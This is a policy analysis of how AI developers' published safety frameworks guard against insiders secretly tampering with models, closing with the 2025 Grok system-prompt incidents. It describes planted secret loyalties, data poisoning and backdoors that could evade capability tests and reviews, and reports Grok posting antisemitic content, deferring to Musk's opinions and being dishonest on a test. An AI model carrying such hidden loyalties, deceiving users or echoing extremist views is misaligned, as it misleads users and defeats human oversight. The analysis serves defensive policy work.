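Amazon's framework states its most useful rule in part of one sentence: "Two-person rules govern all code check-ins". A check-in is when an engineer adds new or changed code to the code a team shares. If someone rewrote the program that grades answers in reinforcement learning so that the model scored higher whenever it praised a certain politician, a second person would have to approve the change before it was checked in. The rule applies to everyone who writes code, including senior researchers with full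 access to the weights.

The rule has two limits. A reviewer can miss a subtle change, especially in a long and technical file. The rule also applies only when someone checks code in, and researchers may want to run code before then. Unless Amazon's training systems block unreviewed code, an employee could avoid the second person by not checking the code in. Appendix A doesn't mention such a block.

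Amazon's permission rules cover more than any sentence in Meta's or Microsoft's framework. Engineers and data scientists must belong to the right "Critical Permission Groups", and log in with a physical security token, to "access or operate on any model systems or data". This covers both reading and changing, and both data and weights. Amazon audits the groups regularly to keep them as small as possible, and within teams it updates permissions automatically as people's duties change. An engineer who leaves the data team should therefore soon be unable to edit its files. People still on the team can edit them, and the groups don't limit what changes they make.

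In Appendix A, Amazon also promises "strong separation of duties". It mainly means a division between teams, whereas OWASP uses the term for splitting up the steps of a single change. People who build and run Amazon's data centers can't access the software that runs there, and engineers have no privileged access to services they don't work on. This would stop a data-center technician from altering a model. Inside the team that makes the model, Amazon gives people only the permissions their jobs require, but nothing in the appendix prevents the same person from preparing a dataset and starting the run that uses it.

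Monitoring for insiders works better against theft than against tampering. Amazon does background checks and watches for "unusual access patterns" in employees' use of sensitive resources, such as code repositories, wiki pages and design documents, and a security team investigates anything suspicious. An employee who suddenly downloads hundreds of design documents would stand out, but access patterns would not reveal harmful edits by an employee who opens the same dataset every working day.

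### Zero operator access

One of Amazon's strongest controls restricts operators, the staff who keep its computers running, but does little against the people who train its models. For several services, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has removed all human access to the underlying machines, a design it calls "zero operator access". Outside security specialists have reviewed this design, which Amazon uses on the machines where it trains and runs its models. An operator can't reach into a machine during a training run and copy or alter the weights in its memory.

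In this arrangement, however, Amazon's model developers are in the position of the customer. They choose the data and code and send jobs to the machines, as an outside company renting the same computers would. Zero operator access protects their work from the people who run the data center but places no limits on the developers themselves.

Two more technical controls would make it harder for an insider to cover their tracks. Each request to an AWS service is cryptographically signed with a secret that never travels over the network, which makes it harder to steal a colleague's credentials and make changes in their name. Amazon also uses mathematical proofs to check critical security software, including the systems that control permissions, and automatically rejects any edit that breaks a proof. An insider would therefore struggle to weaken the permission system unnoticed. Amazon can't protect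 a language model in the same way, because nobody can specify precisely how it should behave in every case.

### Training data, reward settings and training runs

How well each part of a training process is protected depends on which of the general rules in Amazon's Appendix A apply to it, because Amazon did not write the appendix with those parts in mind.

| What an insider might change | Amazon's rules that apply | What the rules leave open |
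|---|---|---|
| Training code | A second person approves each check-in | Running code that nobody has checked in |
| Training data | Permission groups, encrypted storage, a review for unsafe content | A harmless-looking edit by someone in the right group |
| Reward settings | The check-in rule, if the settings are in code | Altered human ratings, or a change to the model that does the grading |
| The launch of a training run | Permission groups | A launch by one authorized developer |
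| Saved checkpoints | Permission groups, encrypted storage | A replacement by someone allowed to write to the storage |

Amazon requires extra login steps and two-person rules for "more sensitive operations", which could close several of these gaps. If those operations include launching a training run, editing an approved dataset and replacing a checkpoint, one employee acting alone would find it very hard to tamper with a model. The appendix doesn't list the operations, so it's unclear whether these three are included.

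Amazon also requires every AI project to pass a security and safety review by one of its central security teams. That team could insist on the missing controls. But the review covers a project as a whole rather than each change, and most tampering would be a small change to a project that had already passed.

The appendix also describes Amazon's practices as of February 2025. Amazon wrote that its security for frontier models "will build on" these practices, but it didn't promise to keep any particular one. The appendix is therefore good evidence that Amazon had a two-person rule for code at the time, but weaker evidence that it committed to keeping the rule.

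The rule is also easy to overlook. In its March 2025 comparison, METR quoted Amazon's main text at length under the heading "Model Weight Security" but nothing from Appendix A. The heading covers only access to weights, so rules about who approves code changes don't obviously belong there. METR kept that definition in its December 2025 update.

### Executives

All three companies leave the final decision about a model to senior leaders, and none includes those leaders among the threats. At Meta, a leadership team approves a release or asks for more testing. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or people they appoint, decide whether to deploy. Amazon sends a report on any model that crosses a threshold to its chief security officer, its lawyers and the senior vice president in charge of the team that developed the model. That senior vice president would also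 be among the people best placed to order a secret change, although the other recipients provide some check.

Microsoft's framework has the most provisions that could help if an executive did the tampering. The framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight. Employees can report concerns about it or about Microsoft's AI governance generally, and the company offers them anonymity and protection from retaliation. Microsoft probably intended these arrangements to keep its risk assessments honest, but an engineer ordered without explanation to add data to a training run could use the same reporting channel, if they recognized that something was wrong.

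### When the measures start

The companies mostly tie their strongest security to the results of capability tests. Meta first tests an early checkpoint and usually repeats the tests as training nears its end. Before training, it estimates a planned model's capabilities by comparing it with similar models. Meta could therefore restrict access in advance, but its table links security to the rating.

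Of the three frameworks, Microsoft's applies earliest in a model's development. Microsoft screens any model that its teams are optimizing for capabilities beyond the current frontier, and any model whose pretraining uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It screens these models during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, then at least every six months. Every model that qualifies for screening gets "robust baseline security protection", which may therefore begin during pretraining. Microsoft doesn't describe this protection. Its promise about insiders applies only to models that a later, deeper assessment rates as high-risk.

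Amazon tests models during training and before deployment, and adds its safety and security measures once it determines that a model has reached a threshold. Its firm commitment is not to deploy such a model without them. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on October 31, describes the same trigger and refers to the same framework. The practices in Appendix A apply from the start, whatever a model can do, so they may offer more protection against tampering than the measures Amazon reserves for dangerous models.

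Waiting for test results before tightening security makes sense if the worry is theft. A stolen model endangers the public only if it can do dangerous things, and strict security for every small model would waste money, slow down research and frustrate staff.

Tightening access after the first tests would be too late to prevent earlier tampering. It would protect an already altered model from thieves, but could make the change harder to find because fewer people would be able to examine the model.

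The tests are also poorly suited to finding tampering because they measure a model's abilities. Microsoft, for example, brings out a model's full abilities through methods such as fine-tuning it and connecting it to tools, then rates what it can do. A secret loyalty changes whose interests a model serves, but needn't affect its score on a test of weapons knowledge or programming. A tampered model could therefore receive a low rating, avoid the stricter security and go on to advise many people.

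Linking protection against tampering to capability also has some merit, because a secret loyalty matters more in a model that can plan and act over several days than in one that can only answer questions. Microsoft's high rating for autonomy describes roughly the first kind of model. But the company would need to have protected the training process before it knew the model's rating. Alternatively, once a model received a high rating, the company could check its records to confirm who had supplied the data, changed the code and started each run, but only if it had kept reliable records from the beginning. None of the three frameworks requires such a check.

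## 2024 and 2025: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA

Five other signatories of the Seoul commitments have safety frameworks. Cohere sells language models to businesses. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, Magic is a startup that builds coding models, and Naver is a South Korean internet company. The chipmaker NVIDIA also develops AI models and lets anyone download many of them.

Naver (2024) published the first of these five frameworks in June 2024 and released version 2.0 in July 2026. G42 (2025) announced its framework on February 6, 2025, and Cohere (2025) released version 1.0 of its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* five days later. Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* was in place by March 2025, when METR included it in a comparison. The current version of NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) applies from August 2025.

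| Developer | What its security measures protect | Are insiders named? | Is unauthorized change covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Models, data and company systems | Yes | Yes, as "modification" and "data poisoning" |
| NVIDIA | Weights of frontier models, training data | No | Partly, as "malicious content" in training data |
| Magic | Weights, code, training environments | Only by implication | Only as "unauthorized access" |
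| G42 | Weights, sensitive data, algorithmic secrets | Not in its security levels | Only as "unauthorized access" |
| Naver | No security measures for models | No | No |

### Cohere's three separate passages

Cohere came closest of the five to describing insider tampering. It mentions unauthorized modification, insiders and data poisoning in three different places but never connects them.

In its introduction, Cohere wrote that managing AI risk in a business includes protecting models and the systems around them "from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". "Modification" would cover secretly retraining a model, and the sentence is not limited to outsiders. But it defines security in general terms and does not promise any particular control. It also concerns the environments in which businesses use the models, and an employee who adds slanted examples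 to fine-tuning data does so long before a model reaches those environments.

Cohere's passage on core security controls lists insiders, alongside malware and phishing, among the risks "that could expose our models, systems, or sensitive data". The word "expose" fits a leak better than a secret change to a model. Cohere's main defense is strict access control, including just-in-time access, under which employees have no standing permission to use a sensitive system and must request access for a limited period. This shortens the time in which a thief could use a stolen password and leaves a record of who asked for what. It would not stop an employee who prepares fine-tuning data from tampering with it, because that employee has a good reason to request access. Cohere singles out unreleased model weights for even tighter internal limits, as the Seoul commitments did.

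Cohere also lists code reviews among its controls. It doesn't say that a second person must approve code before anyone can use it to train a model, so the commitment is looser than Amazon's two-person rule for code check-ins.

The third passage is a table of risks at each stage of a model's life. Cohere lists data poisoning as a key risk when it collects and prepares data and when it trains and tests a model, but doesn't say who might do the poisoning. In its one example of the harm, "malicious actors" exploit a poisoned model to expose sensitive information, which suggests an attack from outside. The table doesn't list poisoning under its separate stage for later fine-tuning, although an employee could easily change a model through a small fine-tuning dataset.

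### Tracing the training data

Cohere's defenses against poisoning could catch an insider, even if Cohere designed them with outsiders in mind. The most useful are its "detailed data lineage controls", which include "tracking the source, pre-processing steps, storage location, and access permissions".

Suppose a vendor delivers 50,000 training examples and Cohere's cleaning software removes 2,000. The lineage record should then account for the remaining 48,000. If an employee adds 300 examples that favor one supplier, those 300 will have no recorded source, and automatically comparing the file with the lineage record before training would reveal them. The record of access permissions would narrow down who could have added them.

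This works only if someone makes the comparison and the employee can't edit the record, and Cohere commits to neither. Lineage also does little to expose tampering by someone whose job is to write training examples. Cohere's data stage includes generating synthetic data, and if an engineer doing that work produced slanted examples, the record would correctly list the engineer's team as the source.

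Cohere also applies supply-chain controls to data vendors and outside annotators, the people who label examples or rate a model's answers. A contract annotator counts as an insider and could skew ratings to teach a model a preference. Cohere doesn't describe the controls, but a company could, for example, have annotators at two firms rate the same answers and investigate where the ratings differ.

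NVIDIA describes a similar record, kept by a data-preparation tool called NeMo Curator. According to Simkin and colleagues, the tool lets only vetted data into training, which reduces the risk of "bias or malicious content being embedded in the model". It records a dataset's sources, the changes made to it and, going beyond Cohere's list, the criteria used to filter it. If an insider loosened a filter to let bad data through, the data's source would still look normal, but an auditor could see that the criteria had changed.

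However, Simkin and colleagues were describing a product that NVIDIA offers mainly for preparing pretraining data, and they didn't say that every NVIDIA team has to use it. They considered it infeasible to enforce specific controls across all of NVIDIA's models, so engineering teams choose the controls relevant to their products, with more oversight for riskier models. An audit would be less likely to expose an insider on a team that had chosen not to keep these records.

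### Tests before release

Cohere considers a new model ready to launch when its tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions". This comparison is a sensible way to catch accidental damage, such as a training change that makes a model less accurate or more likely to write malware.

A model with a hidden loyalty could still pass, as it could pass the larger companies' capability tests. The comparison also works only if the previous version was sound. If someone had tampered with that version and the change carried over, the two versions would match. Cohere also uses red teamers from several disciplines, but they could easily miss a hidden loyalty, as the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment did.

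Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on whether a product is safe and secure to its chief scientist. No second executive has to agree, so the last check before release depends on one person. The framework includes no safeguard in case that person is involved in tampering.

NVIDIA spreads its approvals more widely. It gives each model a risk rating from 1 to 5 based on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A model rated 4 needs approval from a business unit leader, and one rated 5 needs approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. NVIDIA also repeats its risk assessment if someone significantly modifies a component. These rules work for changes that engineers report, but they don't include a way to find secret ones.

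### How NVIDIA would score a hidden backdoor

NVIDIA's method for scoring individual hazards at least takes into account that some faults are hard to find. The formula is:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other four factors from 0.5 to 2, so the total ranges from 1 to 64. A higher detectability score means the hazard is harder to detect, and "latent faults" get the maximum score.

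Simkin and colleagues didn't score an insider's backdoor, but it could be scored as permanent (2), instant once triggered (2) and latent (2). If it appeared only in one narrow situation, it would count as localized (0.5). The total would be 1 × 4 × 2.5, or 10 out of 64, if its probability were very low (1), and 40 if its probability were high (4).

So the result depends mostly on a guess about how likely the tampering is, and companies have little evidence for that guess. The formula also measures severity by how long a hazard lasts and how quickly it begins, not by how many people it affects. A backdoor that helped a small group seize power could score the same as one that made a model recommend a particular brand of printer.

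NVIDIA has two firmer measures, both only for frontier models. It would at first limit access to the weights to "essential personnel", and it would "restrict at-will fine tuning of frontier AI models without safeguards" in NeMo Customizer, its fine-tuning service. The second measure directly concerns changes to a model's behavior. Its stated purpose is to make it harder to retrain a model for dangerous tasks or to refuse less, which seems to be a precaution against customers. If NVIDIA's own engineers could fine-tune only through the service, the restriction would also act as change control on them.

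NVIDIA defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Simkin and colleagues wrote that the company was not developing any, so its provisions for frontier models have little to apply to for now.

### Magic and G42 limit access

Magic names more of the places where someone could change a model than most developers do. Its policy, as quoted by METR, promises access controls and authentication to limit unauthorized access to "LLM training environments, code, and parameters". An employee without access to the training environments could not alter a training run or replace a checkpoint there. The policy lists these measures under the heading "internal compartmentalization", and the word "internal" implies that Magic had its own staff in mind.

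The policy does not address what people with authorized access may do alone. It also takes effect late, because Magic would introduce these measures "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient in one of four dangerous areas, such as cyberattacks or automated AI research.

Magic emphasized security mainly because its other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, generally depend on the models "being securely in our possession". But an insider could remove those safeguards from a model that never leaves Magic's servers.

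G42 has four Security Mitigation Levels, which it describes as protection against theft of weights, breaches of sensitive data and unauthorized access. The level definitions that METR quotes also mention model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. Level 3 security is meant to resist state-supported attempts to "steal model weights or key algorithmic secrets".

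The measures for Level 3 include "multi-party access controls", a version of the two-person rule. For example, a company can split a decryption key between two employees or have its storage system wait for a second person to approve each request. These controls would stop one employee from replacing a checkpoint only if G42 applies them to writing files as well as reading files.

Level 3 also includes a zero-trust architecture, which verifies the sender of every request, even one from inside the company's network. This helps stop employees from getting into another team's systems, but not from altering their own team's data. G42 bases the levels on a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the multi-party rule may not apply while engineers are training a model whose dangers they haven't yet measured.

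### Naver has no security section

Neither of Naver's frameworks mentions model weights, insiders, poisoning or unauthorized changes. The first covered misuse and loss of control over AI. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) shifts the focus from models to the services built on them, including a shopping agent, and aims to protect users from economic harm and unjust discrimination. If someone secretly trained the shopping agent to steer buyers toward one seller, it would cause economic harm. Naver might notice through user feedback or its safety evaluations after launch, but it makes no commitment about who can change the model or how.

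### Business customers and downloadable models

Cohere argues that a model's risks depend on where people use it, and that a business which controls its employees' tools faces different risks from the public using a chatbot. It therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" and considers research on catastrophic risks too immature to build a framework on. By that standard, a company could reasonably give secret loyalties low priority, since the evidence for them comes largely from experiments.

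Selling to businesses removes some opportunities for tampering. In a private deployment, the customer runs Cohere's model on its own machines or in its own private cloud. Cohere has no access to these systems, so its employees can't rewrite the system prompt, loosen a filter or swap the weights after delivery. Customers can also test a model on their own work before relying on it, and a purchasing department might spot a bias toward one supplier that a general benchmark would miss.

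But any change made during training is still present in the model that customers install, and private deployment makes it harder for Cohere to notice, because Cohere monitors use of its models only where it has direct visibility. If Cohere discovered tampering, it would also have to persuade each private customer to install a replacement, whereas a company that runs a chatbot can replace the model for everyone at once.

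Cohere's customers would also be attractive targets for someone who wanted to plant a bias, because they use its models to manage supply chains, analyze legal agreements and summarize job applicants' résumés. Cohere rates discriminatory résumé summaries as high in both likelihood and severity, but classes the harm as unintentional. In its examples of malicious harm, a user asks the model for something bad, such as malware. The examples don't include an employee deliberately training the model to mark down certain applicants.

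Cohere's customers also have insiders. Cohere's "Safety Modes" set how strictly a model avoids profanity, violence and other content, and a customer's administrator could switch to a looser mode without permission. The customer is better placed than Cohere to prevent this, and it would affect only that organization, whereas a change in Cohere's training data could affect every organization that buys the model.

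When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone may retrain their own copy within the license, but the developer can still protect the official version. G42 assigns models suitable for open-source release to Level 1, which it describes as having "no significant security risks". This description, like Meta's entry for openly released models, overlooks tampering before release. Simkin and colleagues acknowledged more generally that there are fewer ways to reduce risk once people can download a model.

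Cohere has since added a protection that its framework doesn't include. In October 2025, Maloney and Parikh announced in *Securing AI supply chains* that Cohere would cryptographically sign the models it shares on Hugging Face, a website for distributing AI models. Cohere signs a fingerprint of the files with a secret key, and customers use the matching public key to check that they downloaded the files Cohere signed. If customers run this check, an employee who can upload files but can't access the signing key can't replace a model unnoticed. However, the signature wouldn't reveal an earlier change to the training data.

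## Grok's altered instructions and xAI's first frameworks, 2025

Insiders at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tampered with its AI at least twice in 2025, according to the company. Both times, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot that also replies to posts on X, the social network Musk controls. xAI published a draft safety framework in February and a full version in August, and the security passages in both are about theft.

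### February: a line about Musk and Trump

Days after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed "an employee pushing a change to the prompt that they thought would help". The employee had come from OpenAI and had not asked anyone for confirmation. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin added that Musk was not involved and that "the system is working as it should".

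Babuschkin had a point about openness. xAI didn't try to stop Grok from revealing its prompt, so outsiders could read the line and object to it. If xAI had hidden the prompt, outsiders would have seen only that Grok's answers left something out.

But by the same account, one employee acting alone could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" Another user replied that of course they couldn't, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control, VentureBeat reported. If De Kraker had understood correctly, xAI lacked effective change control for its prompts, but if the other user was right, someone had approved the line and the company was blaming one employee for it. xAI published nothing that would show which explanation was correct.

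### The draft framework

In its draft *Risk Management Framework* from the same month, xAI concentrated on the risks of people using Grok to cause mass harm and people losing control of it. The draft would apply only to models not yet in development, so it didn't cover Grok 3. xAI wrote one sentence about information security, saying it intended to adopt standards "sufficient to prevent Grok from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor".

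"Non-state actor" excludes foreign governments but could include an employee acting alone, so xAI arguably meant to stop insiders from stealing the model. But "stolen" doesn't cover changes to the model, and xAI made no promise to stop insiders from making them. The draft doesn't mention system prompts, and its safeguards against "attempted manipulation" cover Grok's users but not its developers.

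xAI also planned to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. That might help a worker who saw a colleague alter a prompt, but the draft had no rule about prompts to breach.

The company planned to release an updated version within three months, by May, but did not do so until August. By then, Grok had caused two more scandals.

### May: "white genocide"

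At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X. The bot then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated topics. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions that triggered the claims, including one about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another about a wrestling match. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours, that someone deleted many of them, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

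xAI then posted a statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces in full. It called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", and said that it had violated the company's policies and values. xAI also admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company promised three remedies:

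- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to "ensure that xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review".
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

These were sensible remedies. The added checks would amount to change control and prevent a lone employee from doing the same thing again. Publication would help outsiders notice a change that a reviewer had approved carelessly, and the monitoring team could limit the damage if both the checks and publication failed.

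xAI didn't name the person, describe any punishment, publish the exact wording or explain how anyone got around the review. "Circumvented" could mean that an engineer used an emergency permission, approved their own change, or edited the live settings without going through the shared code at all. Each of these would need a different fix. A rule requiring a second reviewer, for example, does nothing about someone who can edit the live settings directly.

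Some coverage quoted a Grok reply to a user that attributed responsibility to a "rogue employee". The reply is not evidence of what happened inside xAI, because a chatbot has no special access to information about who edited its prompt and can repeat claims from the text it processes.

### July: antisemitic posts after an approved update

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's public instructions so that the bot would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. On July 8 the bot praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day, according to *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025).

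xAI eventually gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company blamed an update to an "upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. on July 7. Before a bot like Grok replies to a post, other software assembles the text the model will receive, including its standing instructions and the conversation so far. The update had accidentally restored old instructions. xAI's engineers tested the instructions and identified three that caused the trouble. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist users.

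xAI did not call this change unauthorized. By its account, the company made a routine update and nobody intended the result. The July posts therefore don't count as insider tampering, unlike the February and May changes. The statement doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the update. If someone did, they missed that it would change what the model was told.

The mistake also exposed a gap in xAI's promise in May to review changes to the prompt. A change to other code could alter the instructions without anyone editing the approved text, and an insider could make such a change on purpose. xAI could guard against this by comparing the instructions the model receives with the approved version and raising an alarm if they differ. Such a check could have caught all three changes, because it doesn't depend on how the wrong text got in.

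### The August framework

xAI (2025) published the full version of its *Risk Management Framework* on August 20, six weeks after the antisemitic posts. The information-security section is now two sentences. In the first, xAI said it had put in place standards sufficient to keep its "critical model information from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor". "Has implemented" replaced "intend to implement", and "critical model information" is broader than "Grok", since it could include training methods. The threat is still theft.

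The second sentence is about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model to imitate them. xAI said it takes measures against people extracting the model's written reasoning on a large scale for this purpose. Distillation is also a way to copy a model without changing the original.

In the rest of the framework, xAI relied heavily on system prompts, the part of Grok that someone had altered in May. xAI lists them as a safeguard against criminal use, alongside training and filters, and says it uses them to tell its models not to deceive people. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests from the same day, calls explicit instructions in the system prompt the "primary safeguard" against tendencies such as deception and political bias.

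Someone who could edit the prompt could therefore remove a main safety measure without changing the model. Under the framework, xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 was dishonest on 43%, apparently with the prompt's honesty instructions in place. xAI reported that these instructions lowered the rate but didn't publish the rate without them, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would still have passed if an employee had deleted them.

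Amazon at least promises in its framework to prevent unauthorized access to guardrails. xAI relied more openly on its prompt but made no comparable promise to protect it.

The framework doesn't mention any of the year's incidents, and the May remedies are almost entirely missing from it:

| Remedy promised in May | August framework | Model card from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Publish system prompts | Not mentioned | States that xAI publishes prompts for consumer products |
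| Stop employees from changing prompts without review | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Monitor Grok's answers around the clock | General statement that xAI monitors Grok on X | Not mentioned |

xAI described its monitoring as "observing and rapidly responding to the presentation of risks" on X, but didn't mention a dedicated team or round-the-clock cover. The model card confirms publication, but it describes one model at one time, whereas a framework is a public statement of how a company will behave in future.

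The August version also weakened one provision that could have helped. In the draft, xAI said it would study the causes of a significantly harmful event and use the findings to improve its practices, but in August it said only that it "may" do so. xAI (2025) replaced this version on December 31 with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*.

### Did xAI carry out the remedies?

xAI did publish its prompts, although its framework left out that remedy. In *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a November assessment of eight AI developers, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute found that xAI regularly released the full prompts for Grok's main products, including the bot on X. Anthropic was the only other company to publish any. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing about the prompts of their leading systems.

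However, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published prompts had never included the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the July posts. This fits xAI's explanation that old instructions had come back by accident. It also means that, two months after the promise, anyone checking GitHub would have read different instructions from the ones Grok was following. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live, because the manual process was "clearly not adequate".

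xAI may later have stopped publishing. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat systems. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page from a service that tracks code projects, lists the last change to xAI's collection as six months old. Neither source proves that the company gave up on the promise, but chatbot prompts usually change more often than that.

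There is much less evidence about the review checks. In a July 2025 letter released by Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a group of lawmakers asked, "What checks and measures did xAI enact?" Jewish Insider quotes a letter from xAI, apparently about the July posts, that reported deleting the instructions responsible and testing more before release. Such tests could catch a bad prompt regardless of who wrote it, provided nobody can skip them. The quoted measures don't include a rule about who must approve a change.

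The July incident was an early test of the monitoring. According to xAI, the faulty update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, which would have been around 3 p.m. Pacific time on July 8. xAI said its staff had noticed the bad replies that morning, so the bot stayed on for at least three more hours. A team on duty all night could have paused the bot first and investigated afterward, although engineers needed time to find the cause and the worst replies may have come later in the day. In May, before the team existed, the unwanted replies had stopped within a few hours.

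### Changes the leadership wanted

xAI itself made most of the documented changes to Grok's politics in 2025. In June, a user on X complained that Grok had described right-wing violence in America as more deadly than left-wing violence. Musk accused the bot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Fortune (2025) reported that in early July, xAI told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased.

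The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This method largely separates the effect of the instructions from that of other changes. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May 16 prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it answered that the left had been linked to more incidents.

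By July 11, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues, according to the Times report quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So xAI's leaders could steer Grok through its prompt, but not precisely. On another occasion, Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a concern of his (New England Public Media, 2025).

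The employee in February and the company's leaders in July both made Grok's answers friendlier to Musk or his opinions. The difference lay in who had approved the change:

| Change in 2025 | Who wanted it | Could outsiders read the new wording? |
|---|---|---|
| February: ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | One employee, according to xAI | Yes, Grok revealed it |
| May: "white genocide" | An unnamed person who got around review | No, publication began afterward |
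| July 4 weekend: allow "politically incorrect" claims | xAI, after complaints from Musk | Yes, on GitHub |
| July 7: old instructions return | Nobody, according to xAI | No, until xAI explained the incident |

Change control can stop the first two kinds of change, but not one that the company's leaders want, because they decide what counts as approved. Few reviewers would block an edit that the owner had publicly promised to make by the next morning. The July 4 change wasn't tampering in the sense used here, since the company authorized it and published the text. People who disliked the new Grok could read why it had changed and use something else.

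An executive could still tamper with a model by secretly ordering a change or having someone bypass the company's rules. The review checks promised in May would do little to stop an executive who could influence the reviewer. Publishing the instructions is more useful because readers outside the company don't answer to its leaders. Automatic publication, which Willison suggested, would be stronger still, because an executive would then also have to interfere with the publishing system to hide an instruction, and more people might notice.

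There is no public evidence that Musk ordered the February or May changes, and xAI denied that he ordered the February one. xAI's account of the May change is plausible, because an employee acting alone could easily have made such a crude edit. A company trying to influence opinion would probably not have had Grok bring up South Africa in a conversation about baseball. But all the evidence about who was responsible comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming an individual.

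A model can also favor its owner without anyone asking it to. In July, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison, that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but had been made by xAI. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. Investigators who find a model deferring to its maker's chief executive therefore can't conclude from that behavior alone that someone tampered with it.

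### From the prompt to the training

The February and May incidents are good evidence that, for part of 2025, xAI couldn't reliably stop one person from changing the instructions of a chatbot in public use. They are weaker evidence that one person could have tampered with its training. To train a similar bias into the model, an employee would need access to the training data or code, would have to get the change into a training run, and would probably leave more records than by editing a prompt. xAI may also have guarded those systems much better than its prompts. In the letter quoted by Jewish Insider, the company wrote that "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning were involved", and that the problem was confined to the software connecting the bot to X.

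However, xAI had published little to suggest that training was better protected. According to the model card, xAI trained Grok 4 on public internet data and on data supplied by other companies, users, contractors and its own staff. xAI filtered this data for quality and safety before training, but the card doesn't specify who could edit the data after filtering or who had to approve changes to the training code.

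Tampering during training would also be harder for the public to discover than a change to a model's instructions. In February, users could get Grok to print the altered instructions, and in May its replies were so out of place that people noticed within hours. A model can't print out its training data, and a careful insider would make the planted behavior appear only in rare situations.

xAI did have one test that could catch a broad political slant, whether it came from the prompt or from training. The company asks Grok pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and a second model scores the difference in tone between the answers. If xAI ran this test after every prompt change, it might catch a crude edit. It would probably miss a loyalty to one person or a bias toward one supplier, which would leave most pairs of answers alone.

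A prompt's effect also depends on how the model was trained. After the July posts, Willison (2025) relayed Ian Bicking's objection that it was credulous to blame them on a prompt, since a small edit couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk, after spending hours on the problem, similarly complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Even if xAI is right that nobody altered the weights in July, it may have trained a model that was unusually easy to push.

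A model's behavior can also change while its prompt stays the same. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was the same. The Decoder suggested that xAI might have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its outputs in some other way. New search results might also explain the change. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone called for more openness about such methods.

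The prompt edits did not affect the version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses, which lacked the public instructions and gave much more neutral answers in the Times's tests. Retraining the underlying model could have changed both versions. Musk expected the next foundation model to be "much better", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). If xAI corrects Grok's politics through training instead of instructions, the published prompts will no longer show what the company changed.

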